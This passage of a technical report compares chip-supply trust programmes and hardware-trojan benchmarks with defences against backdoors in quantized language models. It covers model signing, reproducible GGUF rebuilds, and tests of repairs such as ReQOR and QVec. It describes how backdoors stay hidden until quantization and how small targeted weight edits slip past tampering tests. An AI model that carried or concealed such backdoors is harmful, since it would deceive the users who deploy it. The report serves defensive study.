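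An attacker at the first plant sees the gates but not all the connections between them, which makes it harder to tell which gates handle, for instance, an encryption key. Suppose the trusted plant adds ten wires that pair ten outputs with ten inputs. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to connect them. The attacker can usually rule out many of these, because design software places connected gates close together to keep wires short. If the layout narrows each output to two likely inputs, at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain. Designers can rearrange the layout to remove such hints, but the longer wires can slow the chip.

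The two plants also have to align their layers precisely, and a fault in the finished chip may be hard to trace to either one. Split manufacturing doesn't stop sabotage that needs no knowledge of the circuit, such as making transistors that wear out early, and it doesn't remove a trojan that arrived in third-party IP. In her 2015 testimony, Mak listed unspecified "alternative manufacturing approaches" among the longer-term options and said all of these options had risks and limitations.

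A model's owner could do something similar by sending an outside service only some of the model's layers to quantize. The service would find it harder to plant a chosen behaviour without seeing the whole model. But an owner who can quantize the remaining layers can usually quantize them all, and so would rarely need the service. Splitting up the layers also wouldn't help if the model came from a dishonest source.

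### Trusting people or trusting data

DMEA says the Trusted Foundry program assures both the integrity and the confidentiality of chips. Coleman and a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities agreed that it assures confidentiality, but not that it assures integrity. They found that the program "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice protects the integrity of chips. The panel wrote that it is reasonable to assume that staff with security clearances haven't sabotaged a chip, but impossible to prove it.

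The panel also thought that the department had concentrated on the wrong stage. The table gives the panel's ratings of the risk that someone alters a custom chip at each stage. The panel rated the consequences as high at every stage, so the differences in risk come from likelihood. The last column adds a rough counterpart for a neural network.

| Stage | Likelihood | Overall risk | Counterpart for a model |
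|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | Training the source model |
| Verification | Medium | Medium to high | Testing the source model |
| Mask and wafer fabrication | Low | Medium to low | Quantization or another transformation |
| Packaging | High | High | Assembling and distributing the file |
| Testing of finished chips | High | High | Testing the deployed model |
| Configuration and programming | High | High | Settings and software on the user's machine |

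These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The panel gave fabrication a low rating because an attacker would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip or the process at a modern plant without detection. That reasoning doesn't extend to a stranger who uploads a ready-quantized model, because they face no such checks. For a user who runs standard quantization software at home, though, the pattern is much the same as for chips, with the conversion being safer and the original model carrying the greater risk.

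### Evidence about each chip

The panel reviewed an alternative called microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Modern chip plants already record how each batch moves through their machines, because small deviations ruin chips. The department would use these records to look for tampering. An unexplained delay might mean that somebody had an opportunity to interfere with a batch, and a difference in processing might mean that the plant had singled out the department's chips. The approach also covers design, including layout methods that prevent or expose added circuitry.

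In 2022, a congressional committee argued that this would be more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. The department had replied that it couldn't plan a transition until someone proved the new method protected chips at least as well as the old one. The committee worried that no security method could meet that standard and ordered the independent review that Coleman led.

The panel rejected the name because it thought people could evaluate assurance through evidence and analysis but could not measure or quantify it. The panel still considered the approach promising and recommended using it alongside the Trusted Foundry program.

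A pilot showed that companies could supply much of the evidence. Two teams of defence contractors designed three chips with three sets of design tools and sent them to two foundries, and all of them delivered the data the government requested. The pilot uncovered inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities. But staff compiled the data by hand in varying formats, and the companies' reluctance to share proprietary information was a major barrier. The pilot covered only the department's lowest assurance level, and its assessment of manufacturing was unfinished at the time of the review.

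No accredited plant could make the chip needed for a military GPS receiver project, so the project team spent more than two years getting approval to use a commercial foundry with other safeguards. The contractors then had to hand over their complete designs for checking, but licensing restrictions kept some third-party circuit blocks out of the files, so government engineers couldn't fully rebuild and verify the designs. A user checking someone else's model conversion would have the same problem without the source weights, the exact settings or the sample text.

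How much evidence a chip needs depends on what would happen if it failed. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out three levels of assurance, ranging from systems whose failure would leave essential military capabilities available to those whose failure may threaten the existence of the US government. A less important component can have a lower level than the system around it unless it has a trusted connection to a more important one. For instance, a simple power-distribution chip could bring down everything it supplies.

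The NSA also rates attacks by what they require and how useful they are to the attacker. The first scale runs from an attack that needs one available point of access, public technology and few resources to one that a nation would have to make a priority. Publishing a manipulated model belongs near the low end, since it takes an account on a model-sharing site, published techniques and a modest amount of computing. The attack is hard to target, however, because the attacker usually can't choose who will download the model.

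### Policy in 2025 and 2026

The latest policy allows both approaches. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction in effect since June 2025, directs the department's branches to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. More generally, branches may use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method approved by the head of the branch. The instruction defines evidence-based assurance as justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data. This evidence includes test results and how a project manages third-party IP, and using an accredited supplier also counts as evidence.

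The Defense Logistics Agency requested $135.0 million for all of DMEA's work in fiscal year 2026 and said DMEA would continue to manage the Trusted Foundry program. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* lists a larger request, $512.2 million, for a wider effort to modernize and secure the Defense Department's access to advanced chips. HigherGov's *Microelectronics Secure Enclave* lists another $105.0 million for a new program to oversee investment in secure, state-of-the-art manufacturing and packaging.

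The department depends on more than 200,000 suppliers of all kinds, and GAO (2025) found that the department's efforts to gather information had given it little insight into the vast majority of them.

### When the developer converts its own model

For neural networks, the simplest trusted converter would be the developer, who would release official quantized versions alongside the full-precision model. If the developer is honest and careful, this removes the risk of a dishonest third-party converter. The developer can also test the exact files it releases, which closes the validation-deployment gap for those files.

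The official tests don't cover versions of a model that users make themselves. A developer might publish an 8-bit and a 4-bit version, but a user whose device needs a third format has to convert the model again. The same gap appears when users prune the model or merge it with another.

An honest developer can also pass on somebody else's backdoor. Suppose a company downloads a manipulated model, fine-tunes it on medical questions, quantizes it and publishes both versions in good faith. If the backdoor survives the fine-tuning, quantization will activate it, even though the company doing the conversion is trustworthy.

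If the developer is the attacker, an official quantized version offers no assurance in itself. But once the developer publishes it, anyone can test it, and a single researcher who finds malicious behaviour can warn everyone else who uses that file. An attacker would probably leave out the formats that activate the backdoor, or publish clean versions of them. Users could check for clean substitutes by quantizing the source model themselves and comparing the result with the official file.

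### When an accredited party converts it

The other option is an independent organisation that converts models from many developers, much as an accredited foundry makes chips from many designers. It could adopt most of DMEA's requirements directly by vetting its staff, controlling access to its computers, recording where each model came from and protecting files from tampering on their way to users.

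None of this would stop a backdoor planted by a dishonest source, because a faithful conversion activates it. Accrediting the converter could even make matters worse, since users who trust it may do less testing themselves. Coleman's panel found the same weakness in the Trusted Foundry program, which accredits people and processes but does not establish whether the product is sound.

The converter would therefore have to test what it produces. It has both the source model and the deployed model, so it can compare them. Thorough testing is also worthwhile because one set of results serves every user of the file. Running the 530 prompts calculated earlier for a behaviour that appears 1% of the time would take 2,650 answers across five formats, which is very little work if thousands of people then use the files. The converter could also routinely apply a repair such as ReQOR to every model.

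Most of these tests would still miss backdoors with a secret phrase, like the one Zhan and colleagues built. To be accurate, a certificate would have to list the formats, behaviours and kinds of prompt that the converter tested, rather than just call the model trusted. The converter could also follow the NSA's example and match its effort to the consequences of failure, examining a model that translates battlefield messages much more closely than one that suggests recipes.

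Neither kind of converter can guarantee that the machine running the model is trustworthy. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a model backdoor placed in the accelerator chip, which a trusted model file does not protect against.

### Why the economics differ

The Defense Department had to trust a foundry because it couldn't afford to repeat the foundry's work. Quantizing a model takes far fewer resources. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each is 16 gigabytes. Simple rounding requires reading each weight once, which would take 16 seconds from a drive that reads one gigabyte a second. Methods that run sample text through the model take longer and need more memory, but many users could still run them on their own computer or a rented one.

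A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, and people who run models on phones may have no computer suitable for converting models. Users who cannot convert a model themselves gain the most from a trusted converter. They still do not have to depend on a single organisation, as the department depended on IBM, because several independent parties could convert the same model and compare their files.

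Fabrication is the expensive step in making chips, so paying for a trusted foundry at least secured the step that the department couldn't check by redoing it. With models, the step that most users can't afford to repeat is training the source model. A trusted converter would secure a step that many users can redo themselves, and would leave them just as dependent on whoever trained the model. An accreditation scheme for models would therefore do more good by testing deployed models and examining where source models come from than by securing the conversion.

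## Signing and rebuilding the deployed model file

Several parties who convert the same model can check one another's work by comparing files, but only if honest conversions produce identical files. Software engineers, who faced the same problem with compiled programs, use digital signatures to show who released a program and independent rebuilds to show that it came from the published source code. Model publishers have begun to sign their models, but few publish enough information for anyone to rebuild a quantized model.

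### What a signature proves

A model signature relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights and configuration files, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hashes and confirm that they match the list.

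A successful signature check shows that the holder of the key released exactly these files. Users who check signatures will therefore notice if a model-sharing site, or an intruder who has broken into one, alters a signed model. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for users include confirming that the signature on a Granite model belongs to a particular IBM address.

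The signature doesn't show that the model is safe, because a dishonest publisher can sign a manipulated model. A publisher can add signed claims, such as a test score, but users must still decide whether to believe the publisher.

Often the company that trained a model signs the full-precision files, and somebody else quantizes them and uploads the result. The company's signature doesn't cover the quantized file, because its bytes are different. Whoever quantized the file could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as validly. Checking that the quantized file follows from the signed source requires re-derivation, which means repeating the quantization and confirming that the result is identical bit for bit.

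### Reproducible builds

Re-derivation comes from a software practice called reproducible builds. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical copies of the program. The environment usually includes the build's settings and the versions of other software it depends on.

Rebuilding a program from source protects against an attacker who alters the compiled program but not the source code. Reproducible Builds notes that even the people who wrote the source code can hardly see such a change. If several independent parties rebuild the program and get the same result, a version that differs from theirs deserves investigation.

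Making builds reproducible takes work because compilers and packaging tools insert dates, folder names and other incidental details. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the developers of the Go programming language removed ten causes of variation from their tools, including a default setting for floating-point arithmetic on ARM processors. An outside engineer has since checked more than 2,672 builds of the Go tools, and every one matched. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system are reproducible.

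### An audit of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai wanted to know how many popular quantized models an outsider could rebuild this way. They studied GGUF, a file format used by llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers.

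For one representative file in each, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantization program's version and build environment. The calibration data here is an importance matrix, which contains statistics the converter collects by running sample text through the model. The build environment is the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the quantization program.

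| Information available | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any calibration data, counting weights published with the declared base model | 148 |
| The same, with full-precision weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| llama.cpp release, stated on the model's description page | 19 |
| Build environment | 0 |
| Everything the re-derivation protocol requires | 0 |

None of the 198 repositories contained enough information to satisfy the protocol, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Since no publisher could have met the protocol through the file's metadata alone, Liu and Tsai also scanned all 198 description pages. None stated the compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting. The figure of 148 may be too high, because a fine-tuned model's declared base may be its parent model, whose weights are not the ones the converter quantized.

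The figure of zero out of 198 measures only disclosure. A patient outsider could still rebuild files by guessing the missing details and checking whether the hashes match.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tried this on four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository offered a full-precision Qwen model, its importance matrix, and 4-bit and 8-bit versions, for a total of eight files to rebuild. They compared hashes of the tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) rather than of whole files, because the quantization program also writes local folder names into the file, which can change its hash.

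Using only what the description pages disclosed, they could rebuild one of the eight files exactly. Two details were missing.

One was the recipe, which specifies the precision of each tensor. The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision, even though a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a single 4-bit format, and the program's standard settings chose a different mix. In the three newer models, 75 to 100 tensors differed for this reason. The quantized file contains the recipe, so Liu and Tsai could copy it, but a verifier who does this accepts whatever recipe the converter chose.

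The other detail was whether the compiler had combined certain multiplications and additions into single operations (floating-point contraction). With both details supplied, most of the files matched.

| Files | Rebuilt exactly on x86 | Rebuilt exactly on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Three newer models, 4-bit | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three newer models, 8-bit | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| One older model, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
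| One older model, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, while phones and recent Macs use arm64. The two 8-bit files that failed only on arm64 each differed in a single tensor, where the two processor types store different codes for blocks of weights that are all zero. The hashes don't match because the bytes differ, even though the values are equal.

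No attempt reproduced the older 4-bit file, and the best matched only 170 of 339 tensors. The llama.cpp release used for that file tailored the quantization code to the processor of the machine that compiled it. In January 2025 the llama.cpp project accepted a change that lets people turn off this tailoring for reproducible builds (bmwiedemann, 2025, *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*).

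Liu and Tsai also recomputed the importance matrix from the same sample text, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, yet quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the matrix itself, not just the text used to compute it.

Another test on an IBM Granite model also succeeded once Liu and Tsai supplied the recipe, but its quantized files came from the same publisher as the others. The trial shows that rebuilding can work when a publisher discloses a lot. How often it would work across the roughly 193 other repositories is unknown.

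### Why a compiler setting changes the weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the results of calculations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both steps as one operation and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Both methods are legitimate, and the compiler chooses between them.

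The choice matters because many GGUF formats store weights in blocks, each with its own scale. Each weight becomes a small whole number that the computer later multiplies by the scale. The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest overall error. When two are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps. A weight of 0.352 divided by a scale of 0.100 is 3.52, which rounds to 4, but divided by a scale of 0.101 it is 3.49, which rounds to 3.

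To test the effect, Liu and Tsai quantized one model with 1.5 billion weights into four formats on an x86 and an arm64 computer. Each computer produced the same bytes every time it repeated a conversion, but the two computers' files matched in only one format, an 8-bit format that involves no search for a scale. When Liu and Tsai compiled the program with contraction turned off, the files matched in all four formats.

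Turning contraction off barely affected quality. The model scored 10.750 instead of 10.744 on a standard measure of text prediction, where lower is better, and the difference was within measurement error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not accepted a proposal to turn contraction off by default.

When a rebuilt model file differs from the original, the differences are in the weights, so engineers can't fix them by deleting a date or folder name, as they often can with ordinary software. The converter must either use a setting that makes its output the same in every environment or record the environment precisely.

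### What a manifest must record

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest, a list of everything that went into the conversion.

| Item | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source weights | Identifies the exact model that the converter quantized |
| Recipe for each tensor | The format's name doesn't determine it |
| Hash of the importance matrix, with the file available | Recomputing the matrix gives a different result |
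| Program release, compiler settings and processor type | Each can change the stored bytes |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other non-weight parts | They also affect behaviour, and a chat template can carry a backdoor of its own |

Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, so nobody could quietly remove a report of a mismatch. Users with phones or small laptops could check the log without rebuilding anything. The tool ggufpacker already records these inputs for the models it packages and checks that different machines produce the same file.

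Current standards are less demanding. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance tells producers to sign every model they derive from another, including quantized ones. At the guidance's second maturity level, each model's signature is also linked to the signatures of the models it was derived from. Users can then see who made each version, but can't check that it was derived faithfully from its source. A signature in the OpenSSF format covers a list of file hashes, and in June 2025 the format's optional section for further information was not yet supported.

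*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual proposal to the body that sets internet standards. In its March 2026 version, a quantization record includes hashes of the source model, the quantized model and the quantization program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. A verifier could use the program's hash to recognise the same copy of the program, but not to recreate an equivalent one for another type of processor. Liu and Tsai examined this proposal and other model-signing and provenance specifications, and found that none required either the importance matrix as an input or a usable description of the build environment.

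SLSA, a general specification for software supply chains, has places to record both. An early text of its first version requires a record of the inputs a user supplies to a build, but makes recording the build platform's own settings optional. Liu and Tsai suggest a version of SLSA for quantization that would make the necessary entries mandatory.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) also published guidance on the minimum elements of an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components. The guidance creates no legal duties, but it notes that some jurisdictions may already require certain elements by law. The elements include the model's hash and its lineage, such as the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned. The inventory helps users trace a quantized file to its claimed source, but they need the conversion details to confirm the claim.

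### How much tampering could hide

If untampered builds can differ, a mismatch does not prove tampering. Liu and Tsai examined whether a statistical test could distinguish tampering from normal build variation, much as chip testers try to separate a trojan's effect from process variation.

They measured how much each weight changed in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. In the 4-bit version of the 1.5-billion-weight model, changing the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. To simulate tampering, they moved randomly chosen weights up or down by one quantization step, which typically changed them by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much.

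A simple test can therefore measure the share of weights that changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Across five pairs of honest builds, this share was at most 0.19%. With 0.19% as the limit, the test caught every simulated attack that altered at least 0.2% of the weights. An attacker could stay below the limit and still alter about 2 million of the 1.1 billion weights in this format. A verifier who knew which two build environments to compare could set a tighter limit, which would reduce that number to about 200,000.

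These figures are for an attacker who picks weights at random. When Liu and Tsai instead chose the weights where one step makes the least difference, about 4.7 million edits escaped the test, although edits that small have limited influence. More seriously, a targeted set of edits, each too small for the test to count, changed the model's most likely next word on two of three test prompts. Asked for the opposite of hot, the altered model answered "hot".

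A stricter limit would not solve this, because each targeted edit was no larger than many of the differences that arise in honest builds. Liu and Tsai therefore rely on exact re-derivation. When every honest build produces the same file, an attacker cannot pass off an edit as normal variation, and changing even one bit changes the hash. Chip makers cannot do the same because they cannot eliminate process variation.

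### Checking a sample

A verifier could save effort by rebuilding only a random sample of the file. The 4-bit format described above groups weights into units of 256, and the verifier could check some of these units against the source. The arithmetic is the same as for test prompts. If an attacker has altered 0.1% of the units, the verifier needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995, random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million units, so the verifier would check only about one in 9,000.

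But 0.1% of 27 million is 27,000 altered units, and an attacker may need far fewer.

| Altered units, out of 27 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 27,000 | 2,995 |
| 100 | about 800,000 |
| 1 | about 26 million |

Sampling detects widespread tampering better than a small, targeted change. It may not save much downloading either. If the publisher signed one hash for the whole source model, the verifier needs all of it, about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, to authenticate even one unit. Quantizing a model of this size takes little compute, so rebuilding the whole file is usually the better choice.

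### When the source is malicious

Liu and Tsai set out what re-derivation can establish against different threats.

| Threat | What re-derivation shows |
|---|---|
| Dishonest converter, and all honest builds give the same file | A mismatch reveals the tampering |
| Dishonest converter, and honest builds can differ | A mismatch may be innocent, and a statistical test misses targeted edits |
| Converter who chooses a harmful importance matrix but then quantizes faithfully | The files match, which confirms which matrix the converter used but not that it is harmless |
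| Malicious source model, quantized honestly | The files match, and nothing appears wrong |

The last row matters most for transformation-triggered backdoors. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presented the first such attack on the GGUF family of formats, which earlier attacks could not handle. Any number of independent rebuilders who follow the manifest exactly will produce the same backdoored file, bit for bit, and every signature will be valid.

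Liu and Tsai acknowledge this limitation and say their protocol does not cover such attacks. The error limits in Sharif's proposal are unlikely to help either, because the quantization program has rounded every weight correctly and the errors can look ordinary.

Checking a file by rebuilding it can conflict with the repairs that work against these backdoors. EFRAP and QuantGuard change how some weights round, so a repaired file won't match a standard rebuild. Publishers could resolve this by making the repair part of the build process and listing its program and settings in the manifest, but the repair would then have to be reproducible.

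### Tying a test result to a file

Re-derivation is still useful against a malicious source because it lets many people share the result of one test. Suppose a laboratory quantizes a model and finds that the 4-bit version fulfils harmful requests. Others who quantized the same source may have slightly different files, so the result is only indirect evidence about theirs. But if all honest conversions give the same bytes, anyone whose file has the same hash knows that the laboratory tested the same weights they run. One careful round of differential testing could then serve every user of that version, whether they downloaded it from a trusted converter or made it themselves.

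Rebuilding the file also helps establish whether a backdoor came from the source model or the conversion. If an independent rebuild from the signed source gives the same file, the converter didn't tamper with the weights afterwards. The backdoor could then have come from the source model, or from the recipe and importance matrix if the converter chose them. If it came from the source model, that model's other quantized versions need testing too, and the signature identifies whose key released it.

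Two copies of a model file with the same hash can still give different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's responses can change with the type and number of graphics processors and with how many requests it handles at once. Compiling the model for particular hardware can change its behaviour further. A test report should therefore list the file's hash and the hardware, software and settings that the testers used.

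## What benchmark results show about detection

People with identical copies of a model can all rely on one test of it, but only if the test is good at finding backdoors. Researchers measure how good a detection method is by trying it on known examples, so the published detection rate depends on the examples they choose. Chip researchers have shared one collection of example circuits for more than a decade, and many of those circuits have turned out to be faulty.

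### Why chip researchers needed shared examples

Early teams mostly tested their methods on trojans they had built themselves. Shakya and colleagues point out that such a trojan may suit one detection method and not another. Teams also assumed different amounts of process variation, and some reported detection rates while others reported false alarms or test coverage. Nobody could tell whether one team's 95% was better than another's 90%, or whether ordinary factory tests would have caught the same trojans.

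Trust-Hub gave every team the same circuits, 91 of them by 2017, with notes on each trojan's effect, size and exact location. Most came with a test program that triggers the trojan, and some with a trojan-free version. Shakya and colleagues published the locations so that researchers could check their results, but warned them not to use the locations beforehand because this could unfairly favour a detector.

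### Three sound circuits out of 83

According to Krieg's *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, the collection had grown to 106 circuits by 2023 and become the de facto standard. Krieg, who had earlier helped design the *Malicious LUT* trojan, noticed that some of the circuits behaved oddly in experiments and examined 83 of them one by one.

Krieg treated each circuit as a block of third-party IP that a buyer would install in place of a clean one without any extra work. A circuit was a realistic test only if it had all four properties in the table. The last column gives the number of circuits with each property in Krieg's detailed results, which list 82 circuits rather than 83.

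| Property | Meaning | Circuits with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The design and its trojan both do what their specifications describe | 8 |
| Maliciousness | The trojan harms security, and the attacker can set it off | 75 |
| Stealthiness | The trojan stays hidden during design and testing | 34 |
| Persistence | The trojan survives synthesis and routine optimization | 46 |

Only three circuits had all four.

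One of the failures was a trojan meant to leak an encryption key after receiving four particular inputs in a row. It worked when Krieg simulated the code, but after synthesis the trigger switched on as soon as the circuit started, without those inputs. The trojan also added an output that the buyer would have to connect; otherwise, routine optimization might remove the whole trojan. The trojan works as intended only before synthesis, which makes it almost the reverse of a transformation-triggered backdoor.

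Krieg used a solver to look for inputs that would trigger the trojans supplied as netlists, and in almost all cases it found none. Logic testing cannot detect a trojan that no input can trigger, but a tool that searches for unused logic may still get credit for finding it. Other trojans were too easy to find because they added files or connections that a buyer would notice.

Krieg's standard is strict, and some failures matter less than others. Thirty circuits failed only the correctness requirement. In nine of these, the trojan worked and stayed hidden, but the underlying clean design couldn't send data through its serial port. A detector's result on such a circuit may still be informative.

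Even so, the faults weaken some well-known results. Krieg lists four detection tools as examples of work that used the collection. Three of them, including FANCI and VeriTrust, were tested on none of the designs that contain the three sound circuits. These tools may work well on realistic trojans, but the tests are weaker evidence of that than the detection rates suggest.

### Trojans the detector has not seen

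Even if every circuit in a fixed collection is sound, researchers can fit their methods to the collection, perhaps without meaning to, because they know where each trojan is and what triggers it. *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks* (Cruz, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that inserts new trojans into a netlist. The user chooses settings such as how many signals the trigger needs and how rarely it should fire. The program generates a trojan and checks that it is valid, which should avoid the impossible triggers that Krieg later found.

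COTD, a leading detector, did poorly on the generated trojans. It groups a circuit's signals by how hard they are to set and to observe, on the assumption that a trojan's signals will stand out. It flagged every trojan signal, but it also flagged clean signals in every circuit, because a trojan makes some of the signals around it harder to set and observe too.

Generated trojans are a good test of whether a detector can handle unfamiliar trojans, but they may not resemble real attacks. Krieg left two of them out of the 2023 review because their payloads alter random signals, whereas a human attacker would have a specific goal.

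Detection results also depend on circuit size. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that industrial chips often have hundreds of thousands to millions of internal connections, while public test circuits are much smaller and made by hand. When they generated trojans in industrial-size designs, leading detectors that learn from a circuit's structure failed to find them.

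### How researchers have tested model defences

Most published defences against transformation-triggered backdoors repair models instead of detecting backdoors, but their tests can have the same weaknesses as tests of detection. The table compares the two broadest evaluations of repairs, the QVec study in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* and the ReQOR study by Seo and colleagues.

| | QVec study | ReQOR study |
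|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Two on image classifiers and one on language models, plus versions designed to defeat QVec | Four on language models |
| Largest language model | 2 billion weights | 3 billion weights for three attacks, 7 billion for the fourth |
| Transformations | Quantization to 8 and 4 bits | Quantization to 8 and 4 bits |
| Backdoors that also need a secret input | Image classifiers only | None |
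| Does the method use attack results to choose its settings? | Yes, if examples of the attack are available | No |
| Did the researchers test an attacker who knew the defence? | Yes | No |

Neither study covers pruning, merging or fine-tuning. Attack research is ahead of detection research here. Zhan and colleagues found that their attack through quantization, pruning and merging still worked under most of the choices a user makes, including how much to prune and which model to merge with.

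The attacks in a study can also be less varied than their number suggests. Three of the four attacks in the ReQOR study manipulate weights with the same basic technique. Random noise, QVec and QuantGuard all did well on average against those three but largely failed against the fourth. If Seo and colleagues had tested only those three, the simplest defence, adding noise, would have looked nearly as good as their own.

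Small test sets also leave some doubt. Seo and colleagues used 150 prompts for each behaviour. If a repaired model misbehaves on none of them, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would give about 20,000 bad answers daily.

### Settings chosen with the answer in view

Noise, FlipGuard and QVec all have settings chosen using attack success rates, which a user who downloads an unknown model can't measure.

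Knowing them can make a large difference. In one test from the QVec study, an attack on an 8-bit image classifier succeeded 99.7% of the time with no defence. The researchers then added noise at three levels.

| Typical size of the noise | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 59.2% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 58.9% |

A user who could see only the accuracy column would reject the highest noise level but have little reason to prefer 0.001 to 0.0001. The best result depends on a well-chosen level, so users who have to guess should not expect to match it.

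QVec's results also depended on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose. In a 4-bit test with the same kind of classifier, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of images when there was no defense. When the researchers required the repaired model to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy, QVec reduced this to 10.0%. When they required 98%, no setting qualified, so the procedure made no correction. A defender can set this requirement without knowing the attack, but can't tell how much it weakens the protection.

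### Attackers who know the defence

The QVec team deserve credit for attacking their own method, but one of their attacks was not very realistic. On an 8-bit image classifier, the version designed to defeat QVec left the quantized model 61.2% accurate, compared with 90.2% under the original attack. Few users would have kept a model that inaccurate. QVec reduced the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 8.0%.

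The attack that QVec's developers designed for a language model did less damage, lowering its MMLU score from 39.3% to 36.7%. QVec stopped that attack but not outlier injection, which came from a different team. Developers may stop testing their own defence once it survives an attack, while outside attackers have reason to keep trying. Similarly, in the chip layout contest, the red team got more trojans into the best layouts once it could improve its techniques.

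ReQOR did well against outlier injection with the same settings it used for the other attacks, which is encouraging. But outlier injection was not designed to defeat ReQOR, and no one has yet tested the method against an attack that was.

### What a shared model benchmark would need

As of December 2026, transformation-triggered backdoors appear to have no shared benchmark. Researchers have built common test platforms for ordinary backdoors in image classifiers, but those backdoors are active from the start. Pandey and Ye named their code "quantization-backdoor-benchmark", but their backdoors were also active at full precision.

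In their own comparison, Seo and colleagues ran every defence on the same compromised models, which is the closest thing to a common test. A benchmark would let other teams make the same comparison without relying on the developers of one of the defences.

Krieg's four properties would apply well to model backdoors. The planted behaviour should appear after the transformation (correctness), do real harm (maliciousness), be absent from the source model (stealthiness) and survive ordinary differences in how users convert the model (persistence). Seo and colleagues had to make two such checks. They excluded a Gemma setting in which the source model already misbehaved, and averaged the outlier-injection results over only the eight of nine combinations where the attack worked.

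A good benchmark would also include many clean models, particularly harmless fine-tuned ones, to measure false alarms. Its organisers could keep some of the compromised models private and run other teams' detectors on them, so that nobody could tune a detector to them. This would also reduce the risk of making working attacks freely available. Popryho and colleagues raise the same concern about releasing malicious chip designs.

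### Why most alarms could be false

A detector's false-alarm rate matters a lot because compromised models are probably rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model-sharing site scans 10,000 models, 10 of them compromised, using a detector that catches 95% of compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, it would flag about 100 clean models and 9 or 10 compromised ones.

If a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate screens 10,000 models, 10 of which are compromised, it flags an average of 9.5 compromised models and 99.9 clean ones. Only about 9% of the flagged models are therefore compromised. That percentage depends heavily on how common compromised models are.

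| Compromised models among 10,000 | Models flagged | Share of flagged models that are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 101 | 0.9% |
| 10 | about 109 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 194 | 49% |

The scan is still useful. If 10 of the 10,000 candidates are compromised, it flags about 109 models for closer examination, and a model that passes has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being compromised. Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged models would leave about 9 compromised models and 1 clean one, if the two tests' errors are independent. Two tests that both react to unusual fine-tuning, for example, would tend to flag the same clean models.

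A single test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095% for half of the models it flags to be compromised. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate that low, researchers would have to run it on about 3,150 clean models with no false alarms. Seo and colleagues used three clean models when they measured how backdoors change a model's internal values.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the site responds. If it deletes every flagged model, about 100 honest publishers lose their work. A 1% false-alarm rate may be acceptable if the site only runs more tests or suggests a repair.

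### Claims of real attacks

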